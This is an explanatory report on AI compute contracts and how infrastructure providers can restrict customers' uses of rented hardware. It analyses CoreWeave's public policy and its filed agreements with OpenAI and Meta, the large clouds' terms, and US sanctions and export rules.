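# Compute contracts and restrictions on how AI customers may use the hardware

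## What a compute contract is and who stands where in the supply chain

A compute contract is an agreement for one company to supply another with the computing power, or compute, to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model or run a finished one. Most AI developers rent at least part of the compute they use. A leading model needs thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, with enough electricity and cooling to run them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes renting to the upfront cost of such sites and the savings that come with size. An infrastructure provider is a company that supplies the physical or virtual machines for this work but not the AI model.

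Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26% of that market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The total includes ordinary business computing as well as AI, so a single AI developer's commitments better illustrate the contracts discussed here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026. Most of the money is for computing, and $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

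Compute contracts specify the chips, power capacity, uptime and price. A provider might also want to control what the customer does with the machines, for instance by forbidding work on weapons. Whether it can do this depends first on its position in the supply chain.

### The layers behind one answer

Suppose a passenger, the end user, asks an airline's chat assistant whether she can change her ticket. The airline runs the application but doesn't have its own model, so it sends her question, along with its own instructions, to a model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which charges by the amount of text. The developer's model runs on servers that often belong to another company. Some are in a managed cloud, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft rents out virtual machines along with storage, security and much of the software that keeps them running. Others come from a bare-metal provider,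 which rents out whole physical servers and leaves the customer to install and run its own software. The bare-metal provider may lease its halls from a data-centre landlord, who sells space, power and cooling. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, sells the processors outright.

Each of these stages is a layer. The companies at each layer learn different things about the passenger's question and can switch off different things.

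| Layer | What the company can normally see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The conversation, the user's account, the purpose of the service | One user, one feature or the whole application |
| Model developer | The text that enters and leaves the model; which application sent it | One answer, one account or a model |
| Managed cloud | The customer's identity and bills, the machines in use, activity in the cloud's own tools | An account, a machine or a service |
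| Bare-metal provider | The customer's identity and bills; the load on chips, network and storage | Servers, network access or a whole cluster |
| Data-centre landlord | The tenant, its power draw, who enters the building | Power, cooling and physical access |
| Chip maker | The buyer and the quantity; little after delivery | Future deliveries, support and software updates |

A model developer can refuse one request, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, and still answer others. A bare-metal provider that learns of the same misuse can cut off the servers, but this also cuts off everyone else who was using the model on them. A chip maker can do even less after the sale. Heim and colleagues prefer controls on rented computing to controls on exported chips partly because a provider can end access to a rented machine at any time and set different terms for each customer.

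Infrastructure providers know only part of what customers do on their machines. They already keep billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that these are probably enough to tell the training of a large model from inference (running a finished model to produce answers) and to measure how much compute each uses. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to establish what kind of data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Further research might yield "confidential computing" services that let a customer prove such facts without handing over the code or data.

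These findings help most with rules about scale, such as a duty to report very large training runs. Rules about purpose are harder to police, because the same model can advise airline passengers or draft fraudulent emails, and there is no reason to expect the chips to run noticeably differently.

CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out AI hardware, illustrates what a bare-metal provider can see of its customers' work. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, its managed clusters run without a hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines and sits between the customer's programs and the hardware. Separate processors keep tenants' work apart. CoreWeave monitors chips, network and storage in real time, chiefly so that engineers can replace a failing machine before it delays a job. It also sells tools that developers use to track experiments, serve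 models and monitor AI agents, most of which it acquired with the firm Weights & Biases in 2025. Customers who buy these tools put far more of their work on CoreWeave's software than those who rent bare servers, so what a provider can see depends on the product as well as the company.

Companies also operate in more than one layer of the supply chain. Nvidia makes chips, owns shares in CoreWeave and must, through 2032, buy capacity that CoreWeave's other customers leave unused (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion*, 2025). Google rents out computing and also rents it from SpaceX for about $920 million a month (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, hold stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic has begun to lease data centres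 that partners will equip with power and manage on its behalf (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), and Synergy counts it among the cloud providers, with 2% of the market.

The term "infrastructure provider" therefore describes a role in a particular contract. Amazon has that role when it rents servers to Anthropic, but not when it sells a customer a ready-made model. Heim and colleagues make much the same distinction. Their term "compute providers" covers those who give customers hardware flexible enough that the customers can decide how to use it, and excludes services built around a pre-configured model.

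Each contract in the supply chain is between a supplier and its direct customer. The bare-metal provider has an agreement with the model developer, but not with the airline or its passenger. If the provider wants a restriction to reach them, it needs what lawyers call a flow-down, which requires the developer to impose the same terms on its own customers, who must do the same with theirs.

### The documents that make up the contract

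A compute contract is usually a set of documents. The parties sign a master services agreement once, and it covers payment, confidentiality, liability, suspension, termination and governing law for every purchase. The customer can then place many orders under it over several years, each with an order form that states the product, quantity, start date and price. For example, Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes an order form of September 2025, under a master services agreement, in which Nvidia promised to take CoreWeave's spare capacity.

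Service levels are measurable promises about performance, such as the share of each month the servers must be available. When the provider misses one, the customer typically gets a credit against its bill, and repeated failures may give it the right to end the contract.

The acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with the service. It is usually posted on the provider's website, and a sentence in the master services agreement incorporates it into the contract by reference. Anthropic does the same one layer up, in its terms for schools, which require the customer and its users to comply with a separate usage policy. Providers like this arrangement because they can update one web page instead of amending thousands of contracts. For a customer with billions of dollars at stake, the danger is that a new version of the page could forbid part of its business halfway through the term.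 Its lawyers will try to keep the policy as it was at signing, or to remove it from the contract.

The documents can contradict each other, so a well-drafted bundle includes an order-of-precedence clause that determines which one prevails. Anyone checking whether a provider restricts a use has to read that clause too, because an order form that ranks above the acceptable use policy can permit an activity the policy bans.

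Negotiators are usually more concerned with whether the capacity will arrive and keep working than with how the customer will use it. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) that the customer is often buying a service that does not exist yet and will exist only if a long chain of events goes well. It advises the parties to provide for unfinished buildings, unsecured power, pending permits and late equipment, and to write down who bears the loss if an assumption proves wrong. These risks help explain why so much of a compute contract concerns electricity.

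### Reserved and on-demand capacity

A customer can buy computing in two ways. With on-demand rental, it pays for the hours it uses and can stop at any time. With reserved capacity, it commits to a set quantity for a set period, often on a take-or-pay basis, meaning it pays whether or not it uses the capacity. CoreWeave sells both, but most of its customers sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts, which averaged about five years at the end of 2025.

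Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion on such terms, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It pays only as the providers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's own customers have much more freedom. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could also cost it up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but it can cancel them on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

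The difference between on-demand and reserved capacity matters for enforcing use restrictions. A provider that finds an on-demand customer breaking its policy can close the account and rent the machines to somebody else the same day. With reserved capacity, both sides have planned around the contract, and the provider may have borrowed against it. CoreWeave finances its expansion mainly by borrowing against its take-or-pay contracts, so cutting off a major customer for misuse could endanger the income that its lenders count on. The customer will want to know whether it must keep paying while its access is suspended, and a contract that bans a use without specifying this makes a lawsuit more likely.

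Most on-demand customers accept click-through terms, a standard contract that they agree to on a web page and cannot change. Large buyers of reserved capacity can negotiate to narrow a restriction, get a warning period before any suspension, or refuse the clause altogether if the provider needs the order badly enough. Published terms are therefore a poor guide to what the largest AI developers have agreed to. Their contracts are mostly secret, and outsiders can read one mainly when a company with public investors has to file it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, often with the commercial details redacted.

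### Three kinds of use term

A use restriction is any contract term that limits what the customer may use the computing for. It comes in two main forms, and many contracts also contain a weaker term that people easily mistake for a use restriction.

A prohibited-use clause lists forbidden purposes and allows the rest. For example, it might say, "Customer shall not use the servers to develop biological weapons." Acceptable use policies consist mostly of such clauses.

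A permitted-use clause lists the allowed purposes and forbids everything else, for example: "Customer may use the servers only to train and run its own language models."

A general duty to obey the law does not specify a purpose. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, require each party to "comply with all laws applicable" to its side of the service.

The three lead to different results when the customer does something that nobody foresaw at signing. Suppose a language-model company starts to sell a system for sorting hospital patients by urgency, and the contract doesn't mention medicine. Under the prohibited-use clause above, the new business is allowed. Under the permitted-use clause, the parties will argue over whether a hospital system counts as running "its own language models", and if it doesn't, the customer is in breach until the provider consents. That is a heavy burden for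 a customer over a five-year term in a field that changes every few months. With a list of prohibitions, the provider bears the risk instead, because the contract allows a harmful use that the provider's lawyers failed to foresee.

Under the duty to obey the law, the answer depends on the medical rules of the country concerned, and it changes when they change. The law binds the customer anyway, but including the duty in the contract can give the provider grounds to suspend service or terminate if the customer breaks the law. Without it, a customer's breach of a statute does not automatically give the provider the right to end a long contract. The duty does not cover lawful conduct that the provider finds objectionable, such as surveillance that a government has authorised by statute.

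### Being able to restrict a use, and being right to

Whether a provider can restrict a use depends on law, contract and practice, and a provider may be able to do so in one respect but not another. The law may require it to refuse, as when an end-use control forbids anyone to supply computing for a named purpose such as weapons of mass destruction, but may also limit its freedom to turn customers away. The contract must give the provider the right to restrict the use, and the provider cannot add a ban on its own partway through a negotiated agreement. In practice, the provider must be able to detect a breach and respond without ruining both parties. For example, a bare-metal provider could have a valid clause against election manipulation and never learn that its servers were producing fake voters.

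Proof that a restriction would work does not show that a compute provider should impose it. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should bear legal and ethical responsibilities for AI, including keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, cutting off those who break the rules. Their case is strongest where a public authority has made the rules. A company that writes its own list of forbidden uses needs further justification, because nobody elected it and its interests may conflict with the customer's. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "gain insight" into its business and use that knowledge to compete with it. A rival supplier would learn even more if it had the right to inspect a customer's work for misuse.

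Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 61% of the cloud market, so a ban that all three adopted would be hard to escape, whether or not it was wise. CoreWeave has 2%. A customer it turned away would have other providers to try, although large data centres take a long time to build and much of the existing capacity is already under contract.

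## What compute contracts say about use

CoreWeave's public documents show unusually clearly how use terms vary by customer. The company publishes the standard terms that small customers accept with a click, and it has filed redacted copies of agreements it negotiated with OpenAI and Meta.

A ban on some use has little effect unless other clauses let the provider discover a breach and act on it. A reader therefore has to check all the contract documents to learn which uses the ban covers, whether the provider can change it later, what the provider may look at, and whether a breach entitles the provider to suspend service, terminate the contract or only claim money. The decisive sentence can be far from the ban. In the OpenAI agreement, it comes at the end of the clause on indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses from third-party claims.

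### CoreWeave's public policy

CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) dates from 17 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and reads like a web-hosting company's rules. Customers may not use the service for illegal activity, fraud, infringement of intellectual property, child pornography, intimate images of people who did not consent, incitement to violence, harassment or unlawful drug sales. They may not spread malware, break into computers or intercept traffic. To protect the network, the policy also bans open mail relays, exit points for the Tor anonymity network and mining cryptocurrency without permission.

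CoreWeave's list has no rule specific to AI and does not mention model training, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or election manipulation. The older categories still cover much AI misuse, since a phishing email is fraudulent whether a person or a model wrote it. Instructions for a biological weapon would probably fall under the ban on content that creates a risk to public safety or health.

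It is harder to tell whether a contract prohibits a use that is lawful but objectionable. Suppose a customer trains a face-recognition system for a police force that has legal authority to use it. To object, CoreWeave would have to rely on its ban on activities that are "harmful to others" or that would harm its own "operations or reputation". Almost any unpopular project could fit those words, and CoreWeave adds that its list is not exhaustive. The customer therefore can't tell from the policy whether its project is allowed.

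Some of CoreWeave's rules would also restrict ordinary AI work. Customers may not connect to other networks without express permission. Read literally, this bans developers from crawling websites for training text, but CoreWeave probably did not intend that, because a later item bans crawling only when it impairs the site. Customers also need written consent for any security or malware research on the service, although testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws is now a normal part of AI development.

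CoreWeave may investigate a suspected violation that it actually knows about, but it accepts no obligation to do so. It thereby avoids promising supervision that it might fail to deliver. Once it decides in good faith that a customer has broken the policy, it may remove content, block traffic, or suspend or terminate the service, even if the violation was unintentional or someone else committed it through the customer's account. Customers, by contrast, must report any suspected violation that they know about or reasonably should know about. CoreWeave can change the rules at any time by posting a new version.

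CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to read any information it reasonably believes necessary to investigate a violation of the policy. If a customer with reserved capacity commits a material violation, CoreWeave may suspend access at once and cancel the order at the end of the month. The customer then gets a refund for the unused part of the term, minus a charge for the earlier months at on-demand rates, so it will probably lose any discount it received for committing in advance.

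For trial access, CoreWeave adds a term that the service is not for the benefit of any government agency or employee. Its standard terms leave lawful purposes mostly to CoreWeave's judgement.

### What OpenAI may use the machines for

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. It requires OpenAI to follow an acceptable use policy, but only "in the form attached as Exhibit B", so CoreWeave cannot ban part of OpenAI's business by changing the policy on its website. The filed copy includes only the title of Exhibit B, so the public does not know whether OpenAI accepted the 2021 policy or negotiated a different one.

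Clause 2(a) lets OpenAI use the service "solely for the business operations of Customer and its Affiliates". Although this is written as a permitted-use clause, it does not specify a purpose, so selling targeting software to an army would count if OpenAI made that part of its business. The clause expressly includes services that OpenAI or its users provide to their own customers, which covers both ChatGPT and the models OpenAI sells to other businesses.

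The clause mainly excludes subletting. Clause 3(c) reinforces this by forbidding OpenAI to resell or lease out the service unless both parties agree. A data-centre lease can similarly limit the tenant to operating a data centre, which lets the landlord control what kind of business occupies the hall but not what the servers compute.

The only duty OpenAI has to pass on to its users is to obey the law. It does not have to write CoreWeave's policy into its own contracts, but under clause 2(a) it is responsible if its users break that policy. When it learns that a user has caused a violation, it must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to suspend that user. A user is defined as anyone who accesses the environment that OpenAI runs on the servers. This might mean only people with more direct access, such as engineers and contractors, or it might include everyone who types a question into ChatGPT,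 in which case OpenAI would be responsible for any ChatGPT user who breaks CoreWeave's policy.

The agreement is plainly more permissive than the public policy on one subject, security testing. CoreWeave forbids other customers from doing such testing without consent, but clause 4(b) refers to OpenAI's "right to conduct Customer Security Testing", which includes probing CoreWeave's systems and doing malware research on them. OpenAI must take precautions, hand over the results and accept that any interruption it causes does not count as downtime.

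### When CoreWeave may switch them off

Under the public policy, CoreWeave can suspend a customer whenever it decides in good faith that the customer has misused the service. Clause 2(d) of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI starts from the opposite position. CoreWeave may not suspend access "at any time for any reason", apart from a closed list of exceptions:

- a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension;
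- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave;
- a planned outage to which both parties have agreed;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster or war;
- failure to pay undisputed fees, after notice and time to pay;
- a request from OpenAI itself under the security standards.

Misuse is not on the list of grounds for suspension, so CoreWeave could not suspend OpenAI even if it confirmed a newspaper report that criminals had used an OpenAI model on its servers to defraud pensioners. It would have to wait for a court or a regulator to act. If a court issued an injunction, CoreWeave would have to tell OpenAI immediately where the law allows, share what it knows, help OpenAI challenge the injunction if OpenAI wishes, and use its best efforts to restore the service.

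The agreement also settles who pays for idle servers. OpenAI normally owes no fees for services it doesn't receive during a suspension. The exception is a suspension ordered by a court, law-enforcement body or regulator solely because OpenAI breached the agreement: OpenAI must then keep paying. (The sentence creating this exception cites clause 2(c), on maintenance, but the context makes it fairly clear that the drafters meant 2(d).)

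A statute may forbid CoreWeave to supply compute for a particular use before any authority has demanded a suspension. In that case, the first two exceptions would not apply. CoreWeave could argue that the statute is an event outside its control, because the agreement's definition of such events includes government "actions or restrictions", but it would have to show that the event was unforeseeable and that it could not reasonably work around it. A provider that wants the right to suspend service as soon as it discovers that a use is illegal needs a contract term that expressly grants it.

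Clause 3(a) weakens the acceptable use policy. It first requires OpenAI to use the service in accordance with the agreement, the order form, the acceptable use policy, the maintenance policy, two data agreements and the technical documentation. It then lists the same documents, except the acceptable use policy, and makes a material violation of them a material breach.

The omission matters because clause 10(b) allows either party to terminate for a material breach that the other fails to cure after notice. CoreWeave can rely on clause 3(a) to show that it has grounds if OpenAI materially violates the maintenance policy, but if OpenAI violates the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave must prove that the violation itself was a material breach. A serious violation might qualify, but another clause makes that argument very hard to use.

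### What CoreWeave may look at

Clause 4(a) forbids CoreWeave to access, intercept, use, share or disclose what OpenAI uploads, creates or stores on the servers. Its main exception covers laws, subpoenas and binding demands from regulators. Even then, CoreWeave must get legal advice, give OpenAI written notice beforehand and help it seek a protective order to keep the information confidential. Suspicion that OpenAI has broken the acceptable use policy does not entitle CoreWeave to look at this material.

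Under a common disclaimer in its standard terms and its agreement with Meta, CoreWeave has no obligation to assess customers' data for information subject to specific legal requirements. Clause 4(d) of its agreement with OpenAI changes this to "no obligation (or right)", so CoreWeave may not check OpenAI's data for such information even voluntarily.

The limits extend to operating data. Clause 4(i) allows CoreWeave to compile statistics about its own performance, including uptime, error rates, response times, capacity use and security events. The statistics must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. "Confidential information" covers technical and business facts a party learns by observation, if it should reasonably understand them to be confidential. The size and timing of an unannounced training run might well count.

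This could limit what providers can contribute to oversight. If Heim and colleagues are right about how much providers can infer, CoreWeave could probably tell when OpenAI was training a large model, but clause 4(i) could forbid it to keep the statistics that show this. The agreement allows disclosures required by law, so a law requiring providers to report large training runs would change the situation. Without such a law, CoreWeave is likely to learn of misuse from a lawsuit, a journalist or OpenAI itself.

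CoreWeave must monitor its own systems for security breaches, violations and suspicious activity. The examples in clause 4(g) are attempted break-ins and unauthorised entry to buildings, so this duty probably doesn't permit CoreWeave to examine the purposes of the customer's work.

### What misuse costs OpenAI

The last part of clause 9(c) limits how CoreWeave can enforce the acceptable use policy. If OpenAI or its users use the service unlawfully or in violation of the policy, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is the indemnity in clause 9(b). CoreWeave also gives up any right to end the agreement or an order on that ground. Together with the closed list in clause 2(d), this means that OpenAI may have to indemnify CoreWeave for misuse but should not lose access to the machines because of it.

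In the pension fraud, the victims might sue CoreWeave as well as OpenAI, arguing that it supplied the servers and should have known about the fraud. OpenAI would have to defend CoreWeave and pay any damages a court finally awarded, along with reasonable legal fees. OpenAI would continue to rent servers from CoreWeave.

The agreement does not cap what OpenAI could owe CoreWeave under its indemnity for unlawful use and policy violations. Clause 8(a) limits each party's liability to the other, at a figure that CoreWeave redacted, but exempts this indemnity. Clause 8(b) also exempts it from the usual bar on claims for indirect losses. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to police its users even though its access is secure.

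That incentive depends on somebody suing CoreWeave, because the indemnity covers only claims by third parties. It doesn't cover harm to CoreWeave's own reputation or to people who never sue. If OpenAI used the servers for lawful surveillance that violated the policy, there might be no successful claim, and OpenAI would then owe CoreWeave nothing for breaking the contract. Because the indemnity is the only remedy, CoreWeave would probably also struggle to get a court order requiring OpenAI to stop.

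CoreWeave has redacted the scope of the indemnity from clause 9(b), but clause 8(a) partly reveals it. Clause 8(a) lists indemnities for infringement and for unlawful use or violations of the policy among the exemptions from the liability limit. The conditions attached to them remain hidden. Lawyers often repeat the substance of a redacted term in a cross-reference elsewhere, so it's worth checking for one.

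The sentence after the ban on termination preserves each party's right to terminate the agreement "in accordance with its terms". A court would probably read this as preserving other grounds for termination, such as insolvency or unpaid bills. CoreWeave could argue that it also allows termination for a serious policy violation, but that reading would leave the ban with almost no effect. It is less clear whether CoreWeave could terminate when one act breaches two clauses. If OpenAI diverted the service to a sanctioned buyer, it would use the service unlawfully, for which CoreWeave cannot terminate, and also break a separate promise about sanctions, for which perhaps it can.

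Both companies had plausible reasons to accept this arrangement. OpenAI could plan around capacity that CoreWeave could not withdraw at its own discretion. CoreWeave, which borrows against its long-term contracts, could show lenders income that did not depend on its view of how OpenAI's users behaved. The filed text does not show what either company gave in exchange.

### Which document prevails

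The closed list and the "sole remedy" sentence are both in the body of the agreement. When documents conflict, clause 13(e) gives priority to the order form, then the exhibits, then the body, then the technical documentation. The acceptable use policy is an exhibit, so it outranks the body. If its text matches CoreWeave's public policy, it allows CoreWeave to suspend and terminate for misuse, which the body forbids.

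Clause 9(c) resolves most of this conflict because it applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and CoreWeave and OpenAI define the agreement to include its exhibits. A specific override like this should prevail over the general ranking. Clause 2(d) has no such phrase, so CoreWeave could argue that the policy prevails on suspension. OpenAI would answer that suspension for misuse is a remedy, and that clause 9(c) allows CoreWeave only one remedy. OpenAI seems to have the better argument, but it depends entirely on clause 9(c). If a customer copied the closed list into its own contract without the override, an exhibit might still override the list.

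The filed agreement shows the general rules for OpenAI's orders, but the order form takes precedence over it and is confidential. A particular order could therefore have special rules, including a use restriction, that the public has never seen.

### Meta's agreement and an older one

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, allows Meta to use the services solely for its "business operations". The OpenAI agreement has a similar statement of purpose, but the two contracts differ in almost everything that would happen after a violation.

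Meta's agreement defines the acceptable use policy as the one on CoreWeave's website and attaches the version current at signing. This wording appears to let CoreWeave bind Meta to later versions. The exhibit with the attached version is missing, but the policy on the website is dated 2021, so Meta presumably received that text in 2023.

Under clause 3(a), any use that violates the policy is a breach, though not automatically a material one. If the breach is material and Meta does not cure it after notice, CoreWeave may terminate. Meta must then pay the remaining fees for every order, less anything CoreWeave earns by transferring or selling the reserved servers. For example, if $2 billion of fees remained and CoreWeave recovered $1.2 billion, Meta would lose the servers and still owe $800 million. OpenAI would keep its servers after the same conduct and owe only what the indemnity required.

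CoreWeave also has more freedom to suspend Meta. Clause 2(d) allows suspension at CoreWeave's sole discretion for emergency maintenance, network security and official orders, and doesn't limit suspension to those grounds. The policy separately allows suspension for violations. The body of Meta's agreement outranks the exhibits, but this permission stands because it doesn't conflict with clause 2(d). The policy also allows immediate termination, which does conflict with the body, so Meta is entitled to the notice and chance to cure that the body requires.

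Meta has also allowed CoreWeave to observe more. CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics on it, provided these exclude the data Meta stores or processes. It may look at that data only to provide the service or where the law requires. Another clause lets CoreWeave access information and disclose it to a government body for purposes that include investigating credible security risks and preventing fraud. Unlike in the standard terms, these purposes do not expressly include investigating breaches of the contract.

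| Contract | Stated use | Right to inspect | Right to suspend | Right to terminate for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's public terms, 2021–22 | Anything the policy does not forbid; CoreWeave can change the policy | Any information it reasonably believes necessary to investigate a violation | Immediately, if it finds a violation in good faith | Yes, with a reduced refund |
| CoreWeave–Meta, December 2023 | Meta's business operations, subject to the policy on CoreWeave's website | Monitoring of use; stored data only to provide the service or where the law requires, with some access for security and fraud | For security, emergency maintenance, official orders or non-payment; probably also for policy violations | Yes, for a material breach that Meta does not cure; Meta owes the remaining fees |
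| CoreWeave–OpenAI, May 2025 | OpenAI's business operations, subject to a policy fixed at signing | Performance statistics; stored data only where the law requires | Only on the grounds in a closed list, which omits misuse | No; CoreWeave has only an indemnity |

OpenAI's bargaining power may not explain the whole difference, because the two agreements are 17 months apart and cover different products. OpenAI rents bare servers, while Meta's agreement also includes platforms and other software-based services, which give a provider more reason to monitor use. CoreWeave's need for customers and credit may also have changed between the two agreements.

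CoreWeave filed another redacted agreement on 3 March 2025, with the documents for its share offering, according to Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* (2025). Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces clauses that probably come from it. As with Meta, CoreWeave may access the customer's data only to provide the service or where the law requires. The contract also lists use of that data in violation of the acceptable use policy, but CoreWeave redacted the words that introduce the list, so readers cannot tell whether the customer promised never to do what it lists or only not to do so knowingly.

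A related clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Account Usage Clause in Contracts* requires the customer to make its end users aware of the terms and holds the customer responsible for their compliance. This is slightly stricter than the OpenAI agreement, but telling users about a rule is still weaker than binding them to it by contract.

Under the agreement from the share offering, a customer that puts the service to an unintended use may also lose some legal protection, though it keeps its access. CoreWeave promises to protect the customer against claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property, but may withhold that protection if the infringement arises only because the customer combined the service with something "inconsistent with the intended use". The OpenAI agreement contains the same exclusion.

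### The large clouds: raw machines and AI services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out machines and sell access to finished AI models. In 2025 each published general rules for all its services and additional rules for its AI services. The AI rules name particular uses of AI much more often than the general rules do, but they mostly don't apply to a developer that runs its own model on rented machines.

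AWS's brief general policy forbade illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, encouragement of violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, spam and attacks on computer systems. Its separate policy on responsible AI prohibited particular uses of AWS's AI services, such as intentional disinformation or performing a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. The responsible AI policy also covered other companies' models sold through AWS. A developer that rented AWS servers and installed its own model had to comply only with the general policy, unless its contract added other terms.

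Google and Microsoft went further in their general terms. Google barred customers from using its cloud for "high risk activities", those where use or failure of the service could be expected to cause death, injury or serious damage, and gave weaponry as an example. Microsoft restricted applications in which a failure of its service could kill or seriously injure someone. These clauses seem meant mainly to protect cloud companies from liability if an outage affects a hospital or an aircraft. But Google's could also prevent a customer from developing an AI weapon on rented machines, while Microsoft's would apply only if a failure of its service created the danger.

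Both companies added rules for their AI services about what the models produce and how people use the results. Google's generative AI policy prohibited, among other things, non-consensual intimate imagery and deceptive impersonation. Microsoft's code of conduct required appropriate human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Microsoft sometimes sets rules for much smaller parts of its service. For example, its Azure terms include rules for security and compliance applications, defined as software built exclusively for those purposes.

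The division matches what a provider can see at each layer. A cloud company could apply a detailed list of forbidden AI uses to a model it runs itself, but it could hardly apply one to a bare server.

AWS's standard terms give it wide discretion to suspend customers. ConductAtlas, which tracks the terms of online platforms, reproduces a clause that allows AWS to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determines that the customer or an end user is in breach. AWS can also suspend if the use poses a security risk, may be fraudulent or "may subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability", so it need not wait for anyone to bring a claim. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI covers the same liability risk with an indemnity and leaves the service running.

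Google's terms in 2025 gave a customer 24 hours to correct a policy violation before suspension, except in emergencies. Microsoft agreed to suspend no more of the service than reasonably necessary and to give reasonable notice unless it believed immediate action was required. A developer serving the public might find even a day's notice too short, since it could not move a large model to another provider in that time.

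### How far the published contracts represent the market

The negotiated agreements described above all come from one provider, CoreWeave, which is small compared with the large cloud providers. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts, includes four exhibits titled master services agreement, all redacted. Two of them have the same unusual title and length as the OpenAI agreement and are probably copies of it, which would leave fewer than four separate contracts.

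Filing rules make the sample of published contracts both small and unrepresentative. US securities law generally requires a company to file an ordinary commercial contract only when the company's business substantially depends on that contract. A provider that depends on one customer has little leverage over that customer, so published contracts probably overstate how much freedom a typical customer gets. CoreWeave gave up the right to terminate for misuse in its contract with OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that it would do the same for a small AI company.

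The customer can influence what becomes public. OpenAI and CoreWeave treat even the existence of their agreement as confidential, and CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold, before it files the terms with the securities regulator. CoreWeave redacts terms that it judges are not material to investors. A term that may matter little to shareholders, such as the time allowed to cure a breach, can be important for studying whether a use restriction works.

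Some contracts are not public. A loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to another master services agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI, dated 7 March 2025, two months before the published one, and its use terms may differ. Anthropic signed a multi-year deal with CoreWeave in April 2026 that CoreWeave's chief executive called a "multibillion-dollar contract", but the companies would not disclose precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Without the text of that deal, outsiders can't tell whether CoreWeave now usually offers large developers the terms OpenAI obtained.

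The published agreements show which terms are possible, but they are weaker evidence of which terms are common. CoreWeave signed one major contract that let it terminate for misuse and another that did not. Meta's contract included the termination right, and Meta still agreed in September 2025 to buy up to $14.2 billion more computing power from CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025).

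## What the law requires a provider to restrict, and what limits its freedom to do so

CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would not suspend service over misuse, but a contract cannot make it legal to provide a service that a statute forbids. The main US restrictions depend on who the customer is, where the chips are and whether the provider knows of a military purpose. For most other uses of AI, the provider and customer can agree on what to allow. A provider that wants to forbid more than the law does must comply with anti-discrimination and competition law and, in the European Union, with rules on how hosting companies write and apply their terms.

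### Sanctions

US sanctions cover services as well as goods, so they apply to rented computing without any special rule. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of blocked people and companies, and US companies may not rent servers to anyone on it. OFAC still applies guidance it issued in August 2014, under which a company that is not on the list is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. Embargoes such as the one on North Korea extend to almost everyone in the country.

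OFAC can impose civil penalties on a provider that did not know its customer was blocked. No general rule specifies which questions a cloud company must ask, but this strict liability makes it reckless not to check the names of customers and their owners.

Most large Chinese technology companies are not blocked, so sanctions do not stop them from renting American chips. The US government has tried to limit their access through export controls, which were designed for goods that cross borders.

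### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's user or use within a foreign country. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Virginia, the chips are not exported because they stay in Virginia.

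According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software on US servers, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive controlled technology. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips through the cloud even if shipping them to it required a licence.

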